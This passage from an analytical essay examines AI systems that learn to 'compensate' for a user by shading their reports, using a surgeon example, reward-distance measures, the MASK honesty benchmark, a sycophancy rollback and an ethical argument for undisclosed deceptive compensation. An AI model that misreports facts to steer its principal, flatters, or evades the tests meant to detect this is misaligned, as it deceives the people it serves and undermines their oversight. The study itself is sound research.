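Using the same patients for both histories requires far fewer patients, because most of the variation comes from differences between patients, which cancel out. If the difference between a patient's two reports has a standard deviation of 1, detecting a shift of 0.5 takes about 31 patients, and detecting a shift of 0.25 takes about 125.

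No number of patients can show that compensation has ended, because the confidence interval for the shift narrows as the groups grow but always includes values other than zero. If two groups of 250 patients have exactly the same average report, the 95% interval runs from about −0.35 to +0.35. With 1,000 patients in each group, it runs from −0.18 to +0.18.

The tester can instead show that the average shift lies within a stated bound. This takes slightly more data than detecting a shift of the same size. If the true shift is zero, the tester needs about 1,100 patients per group for an 80% chance of showing, at the 5% level, that the shift is smaller than 0.25. A bound of 0.1 takes about 6,900 patients per group.

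The hospital can choose the bound by estimating how much harm a shift would do. If the surgeon gives reports full weight, a uniform shift of 0.25 lowers her own reward by about 0.06 points per patient. Her day-to-day variation of 1 point already lowers it by 1 point, so a bound of 0.25 seems strict enough for her.

But a bound on the average doesn't rule out serious errors in a few cases. When the surgeon decides only whether to operate, an AI with b̂ = 1.5 lowers its reports only for patients just above her cut-off, between 5 and 5.5. If it lowers each report just enough to change her decision, the average shift over all patients is about −0.01. With groups of different patients and σ = 2, the tester would need about 400,000 patients per group to detect that shift. Yet one patient in 20 misses an operation that the surgeon would have wanted. The tester would find this quickly by testing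 patients just above her cut-off.

A test can also miss distortion that affects only a few users. The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated users' ratings exploited as few as 2% of those users. If a tester draws 300 users at random and finds no distortion for any of them, the true share of affected users could still be as high as 1%.

Any bound also applies only to the version tested. An AI that keeps learning can start to compensate later.

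### Why a small reward distance doesn't settle the matter

Reward-learning researchers often compare the learned reward with the true one instead of looking at reports. Regret is the measure closest to what users care about. It is how much less of the user's true reward the AI's policy gets than the best policy would.

The usual way to measure regret is to train a policy on the learned reward and watch what it does. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) object in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that this takes a lot of computation, can't distinguish a bad reward from bad training, and covers only the test environment. For example, if a user prefers A to B and B to C, an AI that has learned the order A, C, B will still choose A, so the mistake appears only when A is unavailable.

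Their alternative, EPIC, compares two reward functions without training anything. It first removes potential shaping, which never changes the best policy. It then computes the correlation ρ between the two rewards over a chosen set of situations, the coverage distribution, and converts it into a distance:

D = √((1 − ρ)/2).

The distance is 0 between rewards that differ only by shaping, an added constant or a positive multiple, and 1 between exact opposites. Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance guarantees low regret for the best policies, as long as the coverage distribution includes the situations those policies lead to.

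The surgeon's case shows how little we can learn about the shift from the distance. Since each patient is a separate decision, EPIC reduces to the correlation between her true reward and the learned one. Suppose the AI learns from her real decisions, and the tester uses decisions spread evenly over some range above and below severity.

| Learned reward | Range of decisions | EPIC distance from her true reward | Shift in reports |
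|---|---|---|---|
| Best at 1.5 points above severity, squared penalty | 0 to 4 points above severity | 0.38 | −0.5 |
| Best at 1.5 points above severity, squared penalty | 10 points below to 10 above | 0.07 | −0.5 |
| Best at 2 points above severity, penalty in proportion to the miss | 10 points below to 10 above | 0.14 | 0 |

The first two rows describe the same AI, but it looks five times closer to her true reward when the tester includes extreme decisions. The AI in the last row never shades a report, yet it is twice as far from her true reward as the AI in the second row, which shades every report.

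Poor coverage can also make a much worse reward look close to the true one. Gleave and colleagues built such a reward to fool their own method and called it Mirage. In a maze where the agent must go around a wall to reach a goal, Mirage matches the true reward everywhere except near a distant spot, where it is higher than at the goal. On data from an agent that moved at random, Mirage was 0.017 from the true reward, closer than a learned reward at 0.036 that trained a good policy. An agent trained on Mirage scored −30.4, against −5.2 for one trained on the true reward. When the researchers mixed random movement with expert play, the data covered more of the maze and Mirage's distance from the true reward rose to 0.397.

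Very broad coverage also has a drawback. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC can evaluate a learned reward outside its training data, where the reward's values are inaccurate. The paper proposes a distance, DARD, that takes into account how the environment works.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, go further with a family of distances that also ignore shifts of reward between outcomes that leave each action's average unchanged. A STARC distance of zero means that the two rewards rank every possible policy in the same order. The distance also bounds regret from both sides. Suppose the learned reward prefers one policy to another. By the true reward, switching to the preferred policy can lose at most a fixed multiple of

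(reward of the best policy − reward of the worst policy) × distance,

and for some pair of policies, the loss is at least a smaller fixed multiple of the same product. The lower bound means that a large distance always signals a possible loss, which EPIC can't guarantee.

In tests on 49,152 pairs of random rewards in small random environments, the standard STARC distance between rewards had a correlation of 0.86 with regret, compared with 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD. In the version used in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), which runs from 0 to 1, almost all pairs of rewards are close to 0.5 apart. A distance of 0.5 therefore means that the learned reward is unrelated to the user's, rather than half right.

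Estimates of the distance can be far off. In a simulated robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues compared the true reward with a version that differed only by shaping. The real distance was 0, but they estimated it at about 0.9. For a reward with the opposite sign, they estimated about 1.7. They think the error arose because the method adds up absolute values, so noise always increases the total. The estimates still ranked the rewards in the right order, but a tester could not have used them to show that a learned reward matched the surgeon's exactly, even if it did.

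Even a perfect estimate of the distance between the AI's reward and the surgeon's wouldn't determine how far the AI shifts its reports. An AI with her exact reward, at distance zero, still compensates if she underuses its reports. An AI that is badly wrong about her wishes can report honestly if its prediction of her response is wrong in the same way. Measuring regret would miss any false report that leads to the same decision as an honest one.

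These measures compare rewards, but a shift also depends on how the AI expects the user to respond. Skalse and colleagues leave settings with several agents for future work. Gleave and colleagues note that the true reward is rarely available outside benchmarks. They suggest comparing reward models trained in different ways and trusting a result more when several methods reach it. But every method that treats the surgeon's mistakes as wishes could reach the same wrong answer.

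### Tests of language models

MASK comes closest to the test that compares a report with the AI's own estimate. It contains 1,500 examples, 1,000 of them public. Each has a fact to check, a prompt that pressures the model to misstate it, and neutral questions about the same fact. A second language model works out which answer each response gives, and a program compares the answer given under pressure with the belief inferred from the neutral questions. Refusals and evasive answers don't count as lies.

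Ren and colleagues tested 30 models, and none was openly honest in more than 46% of cases. Among the ten models in their main comparison, the share of lies ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Models trained with more computing power knew more facts but weren't more honest. These models date from early 2025 or before. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) used the same benchmark and found that Llama-3.3-70B was honest in 54% of cases, and in up to 81% after the researchers changed its internal activations to favour honesty.

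Two checks provide some evidence that the benchmark measures what it should. When the researchers asked GPT-4o afterwards, in a neutral setting, whether it had lied, its answers matched the benchmark's verdicts in 84% of the cases where it had been clearly honest or dishonest. The automatic scoring agreed with human labels in 86% of a sample of 150. This level of agreement is high enough to show that lying is common, but too low to measure how often a model lies when it does so in only a few per cent of cases.

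MASK measures whether a model's statements differ from its beliefs, as a compensating AI's would. However, it records only whether a model lied, not by how much or in which direction, and it doesn't cover withheld information. The pressure to lie comes from the prompt, not from the model's prediction of what a particular reader will do, so a model could do well on MASK and still slant its reports to one surgeon.

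Other studies vary the user. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 on the same multiple-choice questions, with different short biographies of the user and with no biography. All three models answered questions about common misconceptions less accurately for users with less education or weaker English. The drop on science questions was clearest for Claude. Claude also refused to answer less educated foreign users about 11% of the time, compared with 4% when there was no biography.

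This design detects factual answers that change with the user. It can also find withheld information, since a model that answers a question correctly for one user could evidently have done so for another. But the biographies describe who the users are and not what they do with an answer, so the differences may come from stereotypes in the training data. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest the differences may also arise because less expert raters rewarded answers that confirmed their existing beliefs. They concede that some biographies were caricatures, which may have exaggerated the effect. To test for compensation, a researcher could replace the biographies with records of past decisions and check whether the answers move against the user's leaning.

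*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain and Park, 2025) used two weeks of real conversations from 38 people. Profiles built from users' past conversations produced the largest increases in excessive agreement, 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some models also became more agreeable after artificial conversations that had nothing to do with the user. A test that compares a user's history with no history can therefore pick up an effect of having any history at all, which is another reason to compare it with a colleague's history of the same length. Context made models reflect a user's views more only when they could infer those views accurately. Compensation probably depends on inference too, because an AI can't offset a leaning it hasn't detected.

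*When Personalization Misleads* (2026) shows that a personalised model may answer a factual question in line with the user's history instead of the truth. Its benchmark, PFQABench, scores factual accuracy and personalisation together, so it can show when a gain in one comes with a loss in the other. *OP-Bench* (2026) compares answers with and without memory of the user and finds that memory makes the wording more sycophantic and leads models to reuse similar framings across related questions. As a result, 250 similar questions to a model with memory may provide much less evidence than 250 independent ones.

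These studies mostly find answers that move toward the user, whereas the surgeon's AI moves its reports away from what she wants. If a system does both, the effects can cancel. For example, if flattery raises the AI's reports by half a point and compensation lowers them by the same amount, a test that only compares histories will show no difference.

A tester can distinguish compensation from flattery by taking the treatment decision away from the surgeon. Suppose the AI learns that a fixed protocol will decide the treatment and that she will only read its report. Flattery can still please her, but the AI no longer has a decision of hers to offset. If the AI's reports to her rise when she loses the decision, it was compensating before. If they stay the same, the AI may have been honest all along, or it may be repeating a habit from training, where every surgeon could act on its reports.

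## What is given up when the AI adopts the user's goal

A hospital that can measure how much its AI still compensates must also decide whether it wants the AI to stop. When the AI falsely reports 6 for the patient at 8, he gets the treatment his condition warrants. Once the AI has fully adapted, it reports 8 truthfully, and his treatment is 2 points too aggressive.

The table shows the intermediate stages for a surgeon who takes reports at face value. Each loss is the squared distance between the treatment given and the one the hospital or the surgeon wanted.

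| AI's estimate of what she wants to add | Report | Shift | Treatment | Loss by the hospital's measure | Loss by the surgeon's measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | −2 | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 7 | −1 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 7.5 | −0.5 | 9.5 | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 8 | 0 | 10 | 4 | 0 |

Removing the last half point of compensation raises the hospital's loss the most, by 1.75, and lowers the surgeon's by only 0.25. A designer who cared equally about both losses would stop at an estimate of 1. But the surgeon's loss is only disappointment with a treatment plan, while the hospital's loss falls on the patient who has to undergo it.

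This trade-off comes from the surgeon always adding 2 to the report, not from reward learning. The hospital's loss is therefore (2 + shift)² however the designers trained the AI, and any method that makes the report honest gives the patient at 8 a treatment of 10. He can have both an honest report and the right treatment only if something changes how much the surgeon adds, such as evidence that persuades her, or if a colleague can overrule her.

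If she decides only whether to operate, honest reports lead her to operate on every patient with a severity of 5 or above, although by the hospital's measure surgery is warranted only from 7. With severities spread evenly from 0 to 10, full adaptation gives 20% of patients an unnecessary operation. An AI with an estimate of 1.5 reduces that only to 15%.

All of this assumes that the hospital's measure captures what is good for patients. Suppose patients do best when treatment exceeds severity by g points. They lose g² with an AI trained on the hospital's reward and (2 − g)² with a fully adapted one, so adaptation helps them whenever g is more than 1. That could happen if the hospital's measure included the risks of surgery but left out the pain of going without it.

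### A chat assistant that learned to please

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that gave users' approval more influence over the model, and withdrew it within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how several reward signals score the model's answers in training, on criteria such as whether they are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes to the use of memory and fresher data.

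OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A signal can lose influence this way even if nobody reduces its weight. If the hospital kept its own reward at a weight of 1 and added the surgeon's at a weight of 0.25, the AI would aim 0.4 points above severity instead of at severity.

The new model flattered its users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

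The tests before the launch had mostly looked good. The small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, but none of OpenAI's deployment checks tested for sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company sided with the users and later called this the wrong decision. Its published rules had already discouraged sycophancy. In a passage that The Decoder, a news site, had quoted, OpenAI asked for a "firm sounding board" rather than "a sponge that doles out praise".

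This is evidence about thumbs-up ratings, a poor substitute for R_H, more than about R_H itself. A thumbs-up records how a user feels about an answer at the time, and OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Users could therefore approve of each answer and still be worse off by their own standards, as with the simulated users whose ratings taught a model to manipulate them. Neither OpenAI account gives a figure for how sycophantic the model became or how many people it harmed.

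OpenAI's planned remedies included giving more weight to long-term satisfaction and offering users more personalisation, such as a choice of default personalities. It reasoned that no single default could suit the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. But personalisation also risks making sycophancy worse. OpenAI had seen memory do this in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect, and Jain and Park's results with user profiles also suggest this risk.

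Long-term satisfaction is probably closer to what users want, but it still leaves out everyone else. A man who wants support in a quarrel with his sister may be satisfied for years with an assistant that always takes his side, while his sister has no way to give the assistant feedback.

### When compensation might be justified

Swaminathan and Danks think that an AI sometimes ought to compensate, because even a personalised system shouldn't advance a user's unethical values. They hold that a designer may build compensation into a system, even undisclosed or deceptive compensation, if five conditions are met:

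1. Good evidence shows that the user's values harm certain people, who lose something of value if the AI pursues H instead of G.
2. The designer can justifiably believe that a reasonable person in their position would consent to the compensation if told about it in advance.
3. G has significantly more moral weight than H, and the team could realistically achieve it.
4. The AI compensates no more than G requires.
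5. The AI actively minimises the negative effects of compensating.

They present these conditions as sufficient, so compensation that fails one of them might still be permissible for another reason.

The surgeon's case can meet the first condition if outcome records show that her patients do worse when she treats them more aggressively. Her decisions alone wouldn't be enough, since the extra 2 points may be a mistake.

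Whether a reasonable patient would consent depends on the alternative. He would probably prefer a shaded report to an unnecessary operation, but probably not to seeing another surgeon. The condition doesn't specify which comparison counts. Some patients would rather risk an unnecessary operation than miss one they need.

The moral weights are clear in Swaminathan and Danks's version of the example, where the doctor wants to perform novel and interesting surgeries. They are less clear if the doctor treats aggressively because her patients tell her they fear a relapse more than an operation. G also has to be achievable, and it isn't for a patient at 0 because that patient's report can't go any lower.

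Minimal compensation is harder to achieve than it looks. If the surgeon can vary the degree of treatment, a shift of −2 in the AI's reports is the smallest that produces the right degree. But if the surgeon decides only whether to operate, the AI needs to change its reports only for patients between 5 and 7, and only to just below 5. Training on R_G alone does not limit the AI to these changes, because R_G does not penalize needless misreports.

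Ordinary training doesn't secure the fifth condition either. The false 6 stays on the patient's chart, where an anaesthetist or a night nurse may rely on it. To limit the damage, the AI would need to keep a correct record that they can see and the surgeon can't. R_G doesn't reward this, so the designers would have to provide it.

Swaminathan and Danks add that nobody should deceive or compensate if there is another way to reach the moral goal, though they say other ways of reducing bias have often proved ineffective. An obvious alternative for this hospital to try is requiring a second surgeon's approval whenever she wants to operate on a patient between 5 and 7, which would affect a fifth of her patients.

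Also, the conditions apply to a designer who deliberately introduces compensation, whereas the paper's main argument is that an AI will learn to compensate without being asked. In that case, nobody has checked the evidence or considered the patient's consent before the AI starts shading its reports.

#### The surgeon's autonomy and the patient's claim

The main objection to compensation is that it infringes the user's autonomy, which Swaminathan and Danks understand as the right and ability to make one's own decisions and life-plans. The surgeon still makes the decision, but she bases it on a false belief that the AI chose. They think training her so that the AI needn't compensate would also infringe her autonomy, because it would push users toward the same values. That seems too broad, because if the hospital shows her how her patients fared, it gives her reasons she can examine and reject,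 which a false report doesn't.

The surgeon's autonomy has to be weighed against the patient's claim to proper treatment. Paternalism means restricting a person's choices for that person's own good, but the AI restricts the surgeon's choices for the patient's good. Swaminathan and Danks therefore appeal to beneficence, the duty to act for the benefit of others. In biomedical ethics, neither beneficence nor autonomy always takes priority. Swaminathan and Danks argue that beneficence should prevail when a user's biases are likely to lead to bad outcomes, such as when a judge's biases affect defendants.

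This is persuasive about the surgeon, since another person's operation is hardly part of her own life-plan. But the patient has autonomy too. If she tells him that his severity is 6, he agrees to a milder treatment based on a false number. The five conditions cover whether he would consent to the compensation, but not his consent to the treatment itself.

#### Why asking for consent may undo the effect

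Swaminathan and Danks concede that explicitly asking for consent could undo the benefits of compensation. Suppose the hospital tells the surgeon that the AI's reports to her are 2 points too low, and the AI keeps the same policy. She now adds 4 points instead of 2, so she decides on 10 for the patient at 8. He gets no protection, and his chart is still wrong.

A vaguer announcement would preserve part of the effect but harm someone else. If the hospital says only that it shades reports by 2 points for half its surgeons, she might add 1 extra point and decide on 9. A careful colleague who receives honest reports might do the same and overtreat her own patients by a point.

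Consent works better when the user shares the AI's goal. A doctor who knows she gives advice too little weight, and can't break the habit, might ask for firmer advice and not want to cancel its effect. Swaminathan and Danks suggest borrowing methods from social casework, where a person's own values often conflict. Those methods suit the doctor who wants help against her own habits, but the surgeon who prefers to operate is in conflict with her patient, not with herself.

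### Rewarding an accurate report

If the hospital mainly wants honest reports, it can train the AI on −(m − s)² instead of having it learn the surgeon's goal, using past patients whose severity later became known. An honest report (m = s) then earns the highest reward whoever reads it, so the AI has no reason to join a cycle of adjustments if the surgeon starts to add more.

For a surgeon who believes the reports and acts on her own wishes, this leads to the same treatment as full adaptation, and the same loss for the patient. The two approaches differ when she makes errors. For a patient at 8:

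| Surgeon | Treatment she really wants | AI rewarded for accuracy | AI with her true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to add 2 and gives reports full weight | 10 | Reports 8, she decides on 10 | Reports 8, she decides on 10 |
| Wants to add 2 but gives reports a weight of 0.75, having expected a 5 | 10 | Reports 8, she decides on 9.25 | Reports 9, she decides on 10 |
| Adds 2 by mistake and gives reports full weight | 8 | Reports 8, she decides on 10 | Reports 6, she decides on 8 |

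In the second row, honesty happens to be better for the patient, because the user makes too little use of the report, and this cancels part of her wish to overtreat. In the third row, honesty is worse for everyone, because the user and the hospital both want treatment to match severity, and an accurate report does not correct her mistake.

That last comparison is too favourable to adaptation because it assumes the AI has recognised the mistake. An AI that mistook her 2 points for a wish would learn a reward and still produce the same report as an AI that never tried to learn one.

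An accuracy reward covers only what the designers score. If they score only the severity number, the AI may not mention that the patient is frail, and if they also reward outcomes, it may slant the accompanying text. They can add a line for other relevant facts and score its accuracy too, but free text is much harder to score than severity.

#### A penalty for misreporting

Designers who want to keep the learned reward can add the penalty for misreporting, κ(m − s)², that also stops the two sides' adjustments from escalating. With a remaining gap of e and a shift of x, the surgeon's decision misses the AI's target by x + e. The AI therefore loses

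(x + e)² + κx²,

which is smallest when x = −e/(1 + κ). With κ = 4, a gap of 0.5 leaves a shift of only −0.1. By Liu and Sinchaisri's result on costly adjustment, in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, the gap contributes only about −0.06 if she gives reports half the weight, because shading then has less influence on her decision.

If severities and reports are whole numbers, a finite penalty can remove the shift completely. For example, the AI trained on the hospital's reward has a gap of 2. With κ = 4, it loses 4 points for honestly reporting 8, 5 for reporting 7 and 16 for reporting 6, so it reports 8 without having learned anything about the surgeon's wishes. Any κ above 3 has this effect.

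In the yes-or-no case, a very small penalty would satisfy the requirement of minimal compensation. The AI would still lower reports when this prevented an unnecessary operation, but it would stop misreporting patients whose treatment didn't depend on it. A large penalty would protect the surgeon from false reports but leave the patient worse off. On a continuous scale, a penalty of κ = 4 shrinks the unadapted AI's shift to −0.4 and raises the hospital's loss from 0 to 2.56.

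### What developers' published rules allow

Developers of general-purpose language models have published rules that would forbid or restrict shading even for a good end. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) rules out using the company's models to manipulate people or undermine human autonomy. It also calls for easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information in OpenAI's own consumer products. OpenAI encourages developers who build on its models to follow this second principle but doesn't require it, so the principle wouldn't bind the hospital.

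The *Model Spec* ranks instructions by authority. OpenAI's fixed rules come first, followed by its adjustable rules, the developer's instructions, the user's instructions and finally guidelines that context alone can override. In a list of an earlier version's rules, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, places "Do not lie" and "Don't be sycophantic" at the user's level. The 2025 version lets developers explicitly override defaults at that level. If honesty is still one of them, a hospital that asked for shaded reports would be overriding a default, and the ban on manipulation would be the main obstacle. (OpenAI revised the rules again in August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the changes included a new section on being clear about capabilities and limits.)

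Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026 for its general-access Claude models, is more explicit about well-meant deception. Anthropic wants Claude to avoid even white lies and basically never to deceive anyone. The rule covers misleading framing and selective emphasis, so it would forbid both reporting a false 6 and burying an accurate 8 in text that makes the patient seem healthier. Honesty isn't one of the document's absolute constraints, but Anthropic wants it to function much like one.

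Part of the reasoning is that Claude talks to many people, so a deception that seems right in one case can damage trust in all the others. The wary surgeon's case supports this, because her suspicion left the team worse off even by the hospital's measure.

The constitution also differs from the five conditions on whose consent matters. Anthropic defines deception as creating false beliefs that the person hasn't consented to, and wouldn't consent to if they understood what was happening. The surgeon's AI would be creating false beliefs in the surgeon, who would refuse consent. Swaminathan and Danks consider the consent of the people harmed by her values, in this case the patient, who might agree. A shaded report could therefore satisfy all five conditions and still be deceptive by Anthropic's definition.

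But Claude can be honest without serving the surgeon's goal. Anthropic wants it to consider third parties, much as a contractor builds what clients want but won't violate safety codes. It should disagree with experts when it has good reason, and it can openly decline to help with all or part of a task. An assistant that followed these rules could report 8, object to the operation and refuse to draft the surgical plan. If the surgeon went ahead anyway, the patient would still suffer the harm.

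A strict honesty rule also prevents some helpful distortions. Anthropic wants Claude to express no more confidence than it has. This rules out overstating confidence, which made people more accurate in Vodrahalli and colleagues' experiments.

These documents describe intended behaviour, and trained models can behave differently. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect the *Model Spec*, and the GPT-4o update was sycophantic even though the rules discouraged sycophancy.

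### Agreeing with the user to keep her trust

An AI that always disagrees openly may lose the user's attention. Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, propose switching between an AI that agrees with the user and one that makes up for her weaknesses. In their model, a confident user follows her own judgement whatever the AI recommends. When she is unsure, she follows the AI with a probability equal to the share of her confident cases in which it agrees with her.

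Suppose a doctor is confident in half of her cases, and is right in 90% of those and 50% of the rest. An AI that always agrees with her when she is confident, and is right in 80% of the other cases, raises her overall accuracy from 70% to 85%. Now suppose the AI instead gives the correct answer in every confident case. It contradicts her in 10% of them, and she ignores the corrections. She also follows its advice in only 90% of the cases where she is unsure, so her overall accuracy is 83.5%.

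Amin and colleagues prove that a single model generally can't be the best at both jobs, so they train two. The first learns to predict people's own answers, with more weight on cases where people are confident. The second learns the correct answers, with more weight on cases where people are unsure. For each new case, the system shows the advice of whichever model is more confident, without needing a measure of the user's confidence. In their theory, the advantage over a single model is greatest when the two kinds of case are about equally common and the two models differ a lot.

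They tested this on pictures of five everyday objects, which people recognise well, and five dog breeds, which people often confuse. They simulated people's decisions using 4,644 labels that real participants had given to 500 images. The simulated people were right 65.1% of the time without help.

| AI adviser | Accuracy of the AI alone | Accuracy of the person with its advice |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to agree with people | 61.7% | 60.7% |
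| Trained to be accurate on all cases | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Trained to help where people are unsure | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| Single model trained for the team's accuracy | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Switches between the two specialists | 82.6% | 75.1% |

The agreeable adviser made people more than 4 percentage points less accurate than they were alone. This is a direct estimate of the accuracy lost to excessive agreement, although it comes from a simulation. The switching system did best, but it was also far more accurate than the other advisers, partly because the researchers stopped training the individual models early to leave room for human contributions. Some of its advantage may therefore come from better advice rather than trust. It would also have been right more often if it had decided alone.

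The switching system still compensates for its user, because it changes its advice to offset how she responds. When she is confident and wrong, it may repeat her mistake so that she will listen to it later. It would also support the surgeon who confidently wants an unnecessary operation. In the model this does no extra harm, because she would have operated anyway.

The comparison depends on that assumption. In the doctor's example, agreeing with her confident mistakes gains 1.5 percentage points of accuracy. If open disagreement changed her mind about more than 30% of those mistakes, the AI that always gave her the correct answer would do better.
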